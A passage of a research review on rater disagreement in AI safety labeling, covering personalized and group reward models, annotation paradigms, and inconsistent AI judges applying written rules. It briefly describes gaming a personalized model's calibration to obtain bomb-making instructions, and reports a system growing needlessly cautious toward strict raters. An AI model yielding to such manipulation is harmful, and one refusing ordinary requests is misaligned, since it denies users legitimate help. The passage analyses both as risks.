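A personal reward model trained only on comparisons can't learn where a rater draws the line. Suppose two raters agree that answer A has a severity of 3 and answer B a severity of 5, but one has a threshold of 2 for "harmful" and the other a threshold of 6. When they compare the answers, the threshold t cancels:

(5 − t) − (3 − t) = 2

| | Strict rater (t = 2) | Lenient rater (t = 6) |
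|---|---|---|
| Chooses A as safer | 88% | 88% |
| Calls A harmful | 73% | 5% |
| Calls B harmful | 95% | 27% |

Comparisons between such answers would not distinguish these raters, however many were collected, but a few yes-or-no labels would. Poddar and colleagues replace each person's raw scores with the average probability that an answer beats the others, which puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes training more stable, but it can't recover a rater's threshold, because the comparisons contain no information about it.

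Comparisons can reveal something about a rater's threshold when one of the answers is a refusal, because a strict rater will choose the refusal more often. But a low-rank model has no term for a threshold, so it may represent this difference as one of criterion, by giving the strict rater a higher weight on caution. The system may then become more cautious with that person in conversations where refusal is not in question.

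A developer who wants to personalize a safety filter therefore needs absolute labels as well as comparisons. The developer could estimate each item's severity from the reward functions and each rater's threshold from the yes-or-no labels. By the earlier estimate, distinguishing two thresholds 1 unit apart takes about 30 answers per person on borderline items, several times more than the personalization methods require.

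### When a rater's answers are unstable

People who changed their answers about bookends after a month would presumably change their judgments of chatbot answers too. In the earlier example with weights for caution and completeness, a rater might have a caution weight of 0.8 on half of all occasions and 0.2 on the other half. This rater would choose painkiller answer A 55% of the time. The single caution weight that best fits these choices is 0.54, which would suit a rater who always gives the two criteria roughly equal weight. A rater who picks at random would get a similar weight, 0.57.

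The three raters would behave differently on other questions. If one answer is both more cautious and more complete, the balanced rater and the switching rater will usually choose it, while the random rater will choose it only half the time. The switching rater's answers should also be more consistent within a session than across sessions. A developer who keeps only the fitted weights would miss both differences, and might give all three raters compromise answers that suit only one of them.

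Poddar and colleagues tested their method by flipping some of the answers it used to infer a person's type. It beat the pooled reward with 25% flipped, and matched it with 50% flipped, when the answers contained no information. Two copies of the same answers, each with a random 25% flipped, would differ on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), which is more than the students changed in the retests. So random inconsistency at this level doesn't necessarily prevent personalization from working. But the researchers flipped each answer independently and only after training, so the test doesn't cover people who switch criteria or models that learn from inconsistent raters.

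### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can also model groups instead of individuals. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort raters into groups by alternating between two steps: assigning raters to the reward model that best explains their choices, and refitting each model to its raters. They then train one system to maximize the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Suppose there are two possible responses:

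| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Response Y | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

Chakraborty and colleagues' method chooses Y, which gives the worst-off group 3 more units but lowers the average by 2.6. They prove that a system trained on a pooled reward must fall short of some groups' ideal, and that the shortfall grows as a group becomes smaller and more distinctive. But their method also produces a single system for everyone, so it redistributes the loss without eliminating it.

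Shirali and colleagues' argument against such rules, that votes can't show which group is worst off, applies here too. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) show that in their model the lowest-reward group is the one whose ideal system would spread its answers most evenly. That group could have urgent needs, but it could equally be one that doesn't much care which answer it gets.

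Small groups are also hard to serve because a reward model trained on few labels is inaccurate. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment in which most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The method served the minority poorly until that group made up about 20% of raters. They then applied the low-rank idea to groups, learning shared functions from everyone and separate weights for each group, which raised win rates by up to 20%. Their analysis also implies that targeting the worst-off group takes extra data, and that the extra amount can grow 16-fold when the smallest difference between groups, on their measure, is halved.

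*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes a method that doesn't use reward models. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from a random group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, and scales the update to the system by the new weight. Groups that the system fits badly therefore gain more influence over training.

Always training on the lowest group reward doesn't necessarily help the group with that reward. In *APPA* (2026), this gave fairly even results, but both the worst-served group and the average did worse than under a method that adapts the groups' weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also favors adaptive weights. With its two best measures of reward, the worst-served group scored 0.89 to 0.94, close to the average of 0.90 to 0.95. Training on the highest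 group reward could raise the average at the expense of marginalized groups.

### What a group says about a person

Group methods and juries both rely on group membership to help predict how people judge. Gordon and colleagues found some support for this. Their standard classifier had an average error of 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, so ignoring identity made it less accurate for some groups than others. But a version of the jury model whose only information about raters was their groups had an overall error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the full model's improvement came from information specific to each rater.

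In PluriHarms, raters' traits explained even less. But Li and colleagues found that a trait's effect can depend on the prompt's subject. Race and ethnicity didn't predict harm ratings overall, but they were associated with how strongly people reacted to prompts involving harm to children. The effects were small, but they suggest that a developer who adjusts for a group's average strictness would miss some of the ways groups differ.

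The two findings are compatible. Suppose two groups' average harm ratings differ by 10 points, and individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25. A random member of the stricter group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 61% of the time. If we instead compare the average ratings of 12 random members from each group, the stricter group's average is higher 84% of the time. Group membership can therefore predict one user's views poorly and still matter a good deal when a developer selects a jury.

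Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, object to fixed demographic labels altogether, because different parts of a person's identity matter for different judgments. They asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their background had influenced them. The workers named different influences for different texts, and some reasoned from other people's points of view. This is evidence about how people explain their judgments, but the study didn't test whether the explanations predict labels. The process was also slow, averaging 32 minutes for two rounds of rating and reflection, and some workers found it emotionally exposing.

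### Objections to personal models

Many people will never give a developer enough answers to model them well. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, modeling differences between people with too few comparisons per person did worse than ignoring those differences. Shared reward functions reduce the problem, and a method that tracks its own uncertainty can fall back on something close to the pooled reward. These remedies work less well for people whose criteria are rare, because a new user's weights can only combine criteria that earlier raters revealed, and those may not include what the new user cares about.

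Models that share information between similar people can also stereotype them. Gordon and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting individuals and showing where each juror falls within a group's range of views, but they had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of identities. A developer could also choose a jury that skews the result, deliberately or not. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it, which a pooled reward doesn't allow.

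Privacy is harder to protect. Jury learning needs details such as each rater's race and politics, which an attacker might be able to link to a named person. LoRe needs only rater IDs, but the weights it learns for each rater could reveal that person's politics or religion. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters about the risk and using differential privacy, which adds noise so that no one person's data has much influence on the model. But the noise also makes each person's preferences harder to learn, so some loss of accuracy seems unavoidable.

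The most serious objection is that some safety limits shouldn't depend on the user. If ten comparisons are enough to set someone's weights, a person who wants bomb-making instructions could answer them as if they cared only about completeness. A developer can prevent this by applying the same limits to everyone and personalizing only what those limits allow, such as how much detail to give about painkillers. Raters with different thresholds will still disagree about where to set the limits. A jury could set them once for all users, but Gordon and colleagues warn that companies might then blame the jury for decisions that remain the companies' responsibility.

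## Written rules and AI judges as a way to fix the categories

Developers who use juries or personal reward models accept that raters disagree and look for a fair way to use their answers. Developers can instead try to end the disagreement by writing down what counts as "harmful" and training raters, or an AI judge, to apply that definition regardless of their own views. Labeling guidelines already do this partly. If this worked completely, a request would be borderline only because a rule was badly drafted, and developers would have little reason to model disagreement about safety.

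### Asking for views or enforcing a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) calls the two approaches descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive labeling, raters give their own views, as in a survey, while in prescriptive labeling they all apply one view, which the guidelines spell out. A split vote can be a finding in a descriptive project, but in a prescriptive one it means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They object that most datasets follow neither, so the labels can't be used as a survey and don't reflect a consistent policy.

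To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. (Fleiss' kappa is a chance-corrected measure like Cohen's, for more than two raters.)

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
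| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. The detailed guidelines cut the disagreement between two raters from 26% of posts to 6%. Telling people the purpose of their sorting made almost no difference in the experiments on furniture and fish, so the drop is good evidence that detailed rules can reduce disagreement that a stated purpose can't.

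It's harder to tell whether the guidelines removed the borderline cases. In a set of 200 posts, two raters would disagree on about 6% if each rater mislabeled a random 3%. They would also disagree on about 6% if raters split evenly on 24 posts and agreed on the other 176. A majority vote would fix the random mistakes, but the 24 evenly split posts would be borderline cases that the guidelines had failed to settle.

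High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines set a category's boundary in the right place. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written guidelines because they make the chosen view visible, so people can challenge it. But outsiders can only do that if they can read the guidelines. Facebook's 300 pages of guidelines for moderators came out in 2021 only because a whistleblower revealed them.

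### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation of why rules leave some cases unclear. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who bans vehicles with cars in mind has chosen quiet over drivers' convenience, but hasn't yet weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

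More precise wording settles some cases but creates new problems. If the park's rule defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, it allows bicycles but bans electric wheelchairs. An exception for medical devices fixes that, but leaves unclear whether people who rent mobility scooters for fun are covered. Precision can therefore replace a borderline case with a clear but wrong answer, and raters who all gave that answer would score well on agreement statistics. Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, argued that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

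A rule against giving medical advice has the same problem with borderline cases. An answer that lists the usual doses of two painkillers could count as information or as advice, and whoever wrote the rule may never have considered which it is.

### How often judges disagree about the same rules

AI judges now apply many of these rules. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better follows a principle drawn at random from a list. These picks serve as preference labels. The public can see the list of principles but not how each judge interprets them.

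*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how much those readings differ. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with rules based on 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

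Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the common view 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in half of the conversations. However, a disagreement rate of 85% is far too high to be explained by such occasional departures.

He and his colleagues then had an AI model reword five of the most disputed rules. To measure disagreement, they had one judge model read each rule in twelve ways adapted from legal practice, such as narrowly or broadly. The best rewordings reduced disagreement between the readings by 72% to 95%. For example, "must discourage and oppose torture" became "must not promote or condone torture", and the wording on slavery and cruelty changed similarly.

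This example suggests that the judges had been disagreeing about when the rule applies. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe neither opposes torture nor condones it, so it's unclear whether it complies with the old wording, though it obviously complies with the new one. The improvement probably came largely from settling such cases, which is useful but doesn't resolve the hard cases about cruelty. The new rule also requires less. Seven people checked the rewordings, and most of them saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones the researchers selected, but a developer who rewrites rules to maximize agreement could easily weaken them without noticing.

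OpenAI's much more detailed Model Spec also produces disagreement. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated requests that force a choice between two values. They gave three AI judges the whole spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

| Judge | Responses flagged | Agreement with o3 | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
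|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 35.5% | | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 76.8% | |

Fleiss' kappa for the three judges was 0.42. Agreement would be higher on ordinary requests, since the researchers chose difficult ones. Different thresholds explain only part of the disagreement. o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of responses but disagreed on 23% of them, so they must often have flagged different ones. They may have applied different criteria, or each judge's verdicts may vary when it rates the same response again.

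The judges' explanations suggest that, in at least some cases, they disagreed because they applied different criteria. In one case, a model wrote a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the user had asked. The o3 judge passed the response because nothing in it was false, while Claude flagged it as inaccurate because it omitted well-established theories. The spec requires accuracy but, on this reading of the dispute, doesn't settle whether an omission can violate that requirement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight.

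Rules can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. The judges passed every response, although some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing.

### What principles leave to raters

The principles in a list may also conflict. For the painkiller question, "be helpful" favors the answer with doses, and "refer to experts" favors the one that sends the user to a pharmacist. Whoever labels the pair has to decide which principle takes priority. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares this to a judge's discretion in court and measures how much discretion raters have.

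One study used 21 principles from an earlier project that asked about 1,000 Americans what rules AI should follow. For each pair of responses in two safety datasets, GPT-4o judged which response each principle favored, if either. A pair counted as a consensus if at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, as a conflict if principles favored opposite responses, and as indifference if no principle favored either. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts.

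In the consensus pairs, where the principles settle which response is better, human raters chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's early harmlessness data and 14.4% in a dataset from Peking University. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

The 28.9% mixes carelessness, reasons that aren't among the 21 principles, and differences between people and GPT-4o. The raters never saw the principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions, so they were doing descriptive labeling. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, so a rater who disagreed may have had a good reason that isn't on the list. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o applied the principles. GPT-4o's own overall preference went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 7% to 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

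Buyl and colleagues also used the conflict pairs to estimate how each rater or model ranks the principles. Reward models trained on the human labels reproduced the human ranking fairly well, reversing the order of 14% to 21% of pairs of principles. Chat models trained with those reward models reversed 44% to 71%, and a random ranking would reverse 50%. Training may therefore not preserve raters' priorities, though the researchers asked the chat models which response they preferred and didn't examine what the models wrote.

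### One rule or fifty-seven

A single judge can also contradict itself, depending on how many rules it sees. In November 2026, a team at Princeton and the MATS research program published the clearest demonstration so far. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, simplified OpenAI's Model Spec to 57 rules and gave six AI judges 500 conversations. The judges answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to two kinds of question:

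- whether the response violated the ruleset, with all the rules in view
- whether it violated one particular rule, in a separate request for each rule

Judges often found a violation when given one rule but none when given the full set, even though breaking any rule breaks the set. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule about regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. In another example, a chatbot told a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged this to be encouragement to break the law when given only the rule against that, but "encouraging safe behavior" when given the full set.

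With two rules, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 on 40% to 80%.

Part of this growth occurs because each added rule gives the judge another chance to make an error. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of responses each time it checks a single rule. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 4% of responses at least once with two rules, and about 68% with 57 rules. The judge could then look very inconsistent even if it were right every time it saw all the rules at once.

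Liao and colleagues have better evidence that the judges read a rule differently when they see it alongside others. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule while looking at the full set, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate than in separate requests, and the rate was nearly always lower. The judges' overall verdicts matched these rule-by-rule verdicts almost perfectly, so the difference came from how they read each rule, not from how they combined their findings. Many of the largest changes were in style rules, such as "be creative", but some were in rules that OpenAI places at the top of its hierarchy, such as trying to prevent imminent harm.

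The researchers describe the judges as too lenient when given the full set of rules, but the experiment has no correct answers to check this against. A judge given only "be concise and conversational" may be too strict, because it has no reminder that some questions need a long answer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that courts often read one provision in light of the others. Other work has found that AI raters' thresholds also depend on the order of the questions, so it's probably best to treat a judge's strictness as a property of the judge and the prompt together.

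Telling judges to go through the rules one by one wasn't a reliable fix. Forcing them to do so made three of the six more consistent and two less. Two other remedies helped:

- **Training the judge.** The researchers trained one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to make its verdict on the full set match its earlier verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. The training changed 36% of the verdicts on the full set but under 4% of those on single rules.
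- **Rewriting the rules.** One AI agent looked for ambiguous scenarios and another revised the rules to settle them. The two best revisions made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent that hadn't been, and about 4% inconsistent that had been consistent. Both revisions added rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

Liao and colleagues note that the training could equally have made single-rule verdicts match the lenient ones, and they argue that developers should make that choice openly. In many pipelines, developers make it by accident when they train a system on verdicts about one rule at a time and then expect it to follow all the rules at once. The study didn't test how this affects the finished system.

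### Decided cases in place of definitions

Courts narrow the open texture of rules by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. Some researchers want AI developers to do the same. *Case Repositories* (2023), a project that OpenAI funded through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants, describes how experts, members of the public and language models can together build a collection of cases, each with a judgment about how an AI system should respond. The collection is meant to supplement a constitution. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang set out a procedure for using such a collection. Either a person or an AI model can lead the process of finding similar past cases, selecting those that apply as precedents, and judging the new case in light of them.

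Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that a principle such as "avoid harm" works only if the model already understands it as its authors did, and that it's hard to predict how the model will apply it to something new. Detailed cases that share some features give the model more to extrapolate from. Caputo presents this as a theoretical benefit, and a developer would want to see whether judges with precedents agree more than judges with detailed guidelines.

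Exemplar models also work from individual cases, but they describe how people categorize, while precedents are supposed to set how a system should categorize. The models' success in the laboratory is therefore no evidence that precedents would work.

Precedents also have an open texture, because someone has to decide which past case is most similar. Suppose the collection contains one case about an adult mixing painkillers and another about a child taking melatonin. A question about painkillers for a teenager resembles the first because it involves painkillers and the second because a minor is at risk. Raters with different criteria will choose different precedents. Still, their choice would be on record, which it isn't with a bare label, and the next rater could follow it.

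### Uniform policy or preserved disagreement

Even if rules could remove all disagreement, people dispute whether they should. The case for a uniform policy is that deciding what a system may do is different from surveying what people think. Two users who send the same request should get the same treatment, regardless of which rater labeled a similar one. Röttger and colleagues give the example of social media companies, which need models that apply their content policies. Writing a policy down also lets people criticize it, which they can't do when it exists only as the average of thousands of private judgments. But Röttger and colleagues warn that the process of writing the policy can disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in it.

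Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "an end in itself"), argue instead that researchers should now preserve human variation for its own sake, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They say researchers first treated this variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models. They ask developers to recruit raters who reflect the target population, publish each rater's labels, and collect ratings and descriptions as well as comparisons.

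Much of their argument is about consequences, though. They point out that language models can shift people's decisions and political beliefs, and that a model with one flattened set of values could do so at a very large scale. This is a much stronger reason to preserve disagreement about politics than about whether to help someone make a bomb. They also state that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets are pure labeling errors. The figure seems to come from *Diverging Preferences*, which didn't measure careless rating.

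Xu and colleagues accept that some settings need a single decision. For these, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. This would fit a uniform safety policy, because the filter would apply the ruling and whoever next revises the rules could read the dissents.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, propose keeping ordinary methods for ordinary requests and changing the process when values conflict, affected groups disagree or key information is missing. In those cases, a system might ask a security researcher for proof of authorization before helping find weaknesses in software, and pass disputes it can't resolve to people accountable for the outcome. In a small test with 91 artificial prompts and four models, only 14% of responses handled the difficulty as the researchers wanted. The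 proposal depends on recognizing contested cases, which reward models and language models have so far done poorly.

Other researchers care more about being able to trace how a label was reached than about making labels uniform. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, asks developers to log why one principle overrode another, as a judge does in a written opinion. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a simple version in which human raters record which guideline they applied to each item. These records would help diagnose disagreement, because two raters who cite the same rule but reach different verdicts probably disagree about where its boundary lies, while raters who cite different rules are using different criteria. The records would also provide a check on Annotator Policy Models, which try to infer raters' criteria from labels alone.

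People can also give better reasons once they have seen the alternatives. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks an answer into the decisions behind it, such as what to assume about the user, and shows how other decisions would lead to other answers. Some participants compared four sample answers to a controversial or risky request and wrote a description of how an AI system should respond. They then used the system to explore the decisions behind possible answers and wrote the description again. Participants said the system helped them see what an answer depended on. But the study had only 15 participants across three kinds of task, and everyone used the new system second, so simply making a second attempt might have helped. Reasons also take much longer to collect than labels, and the reasons people give may not be the ones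 that moved them. A developer would probably have to reserve this kind of work for disputed requests and use what it learns to revise the rules.
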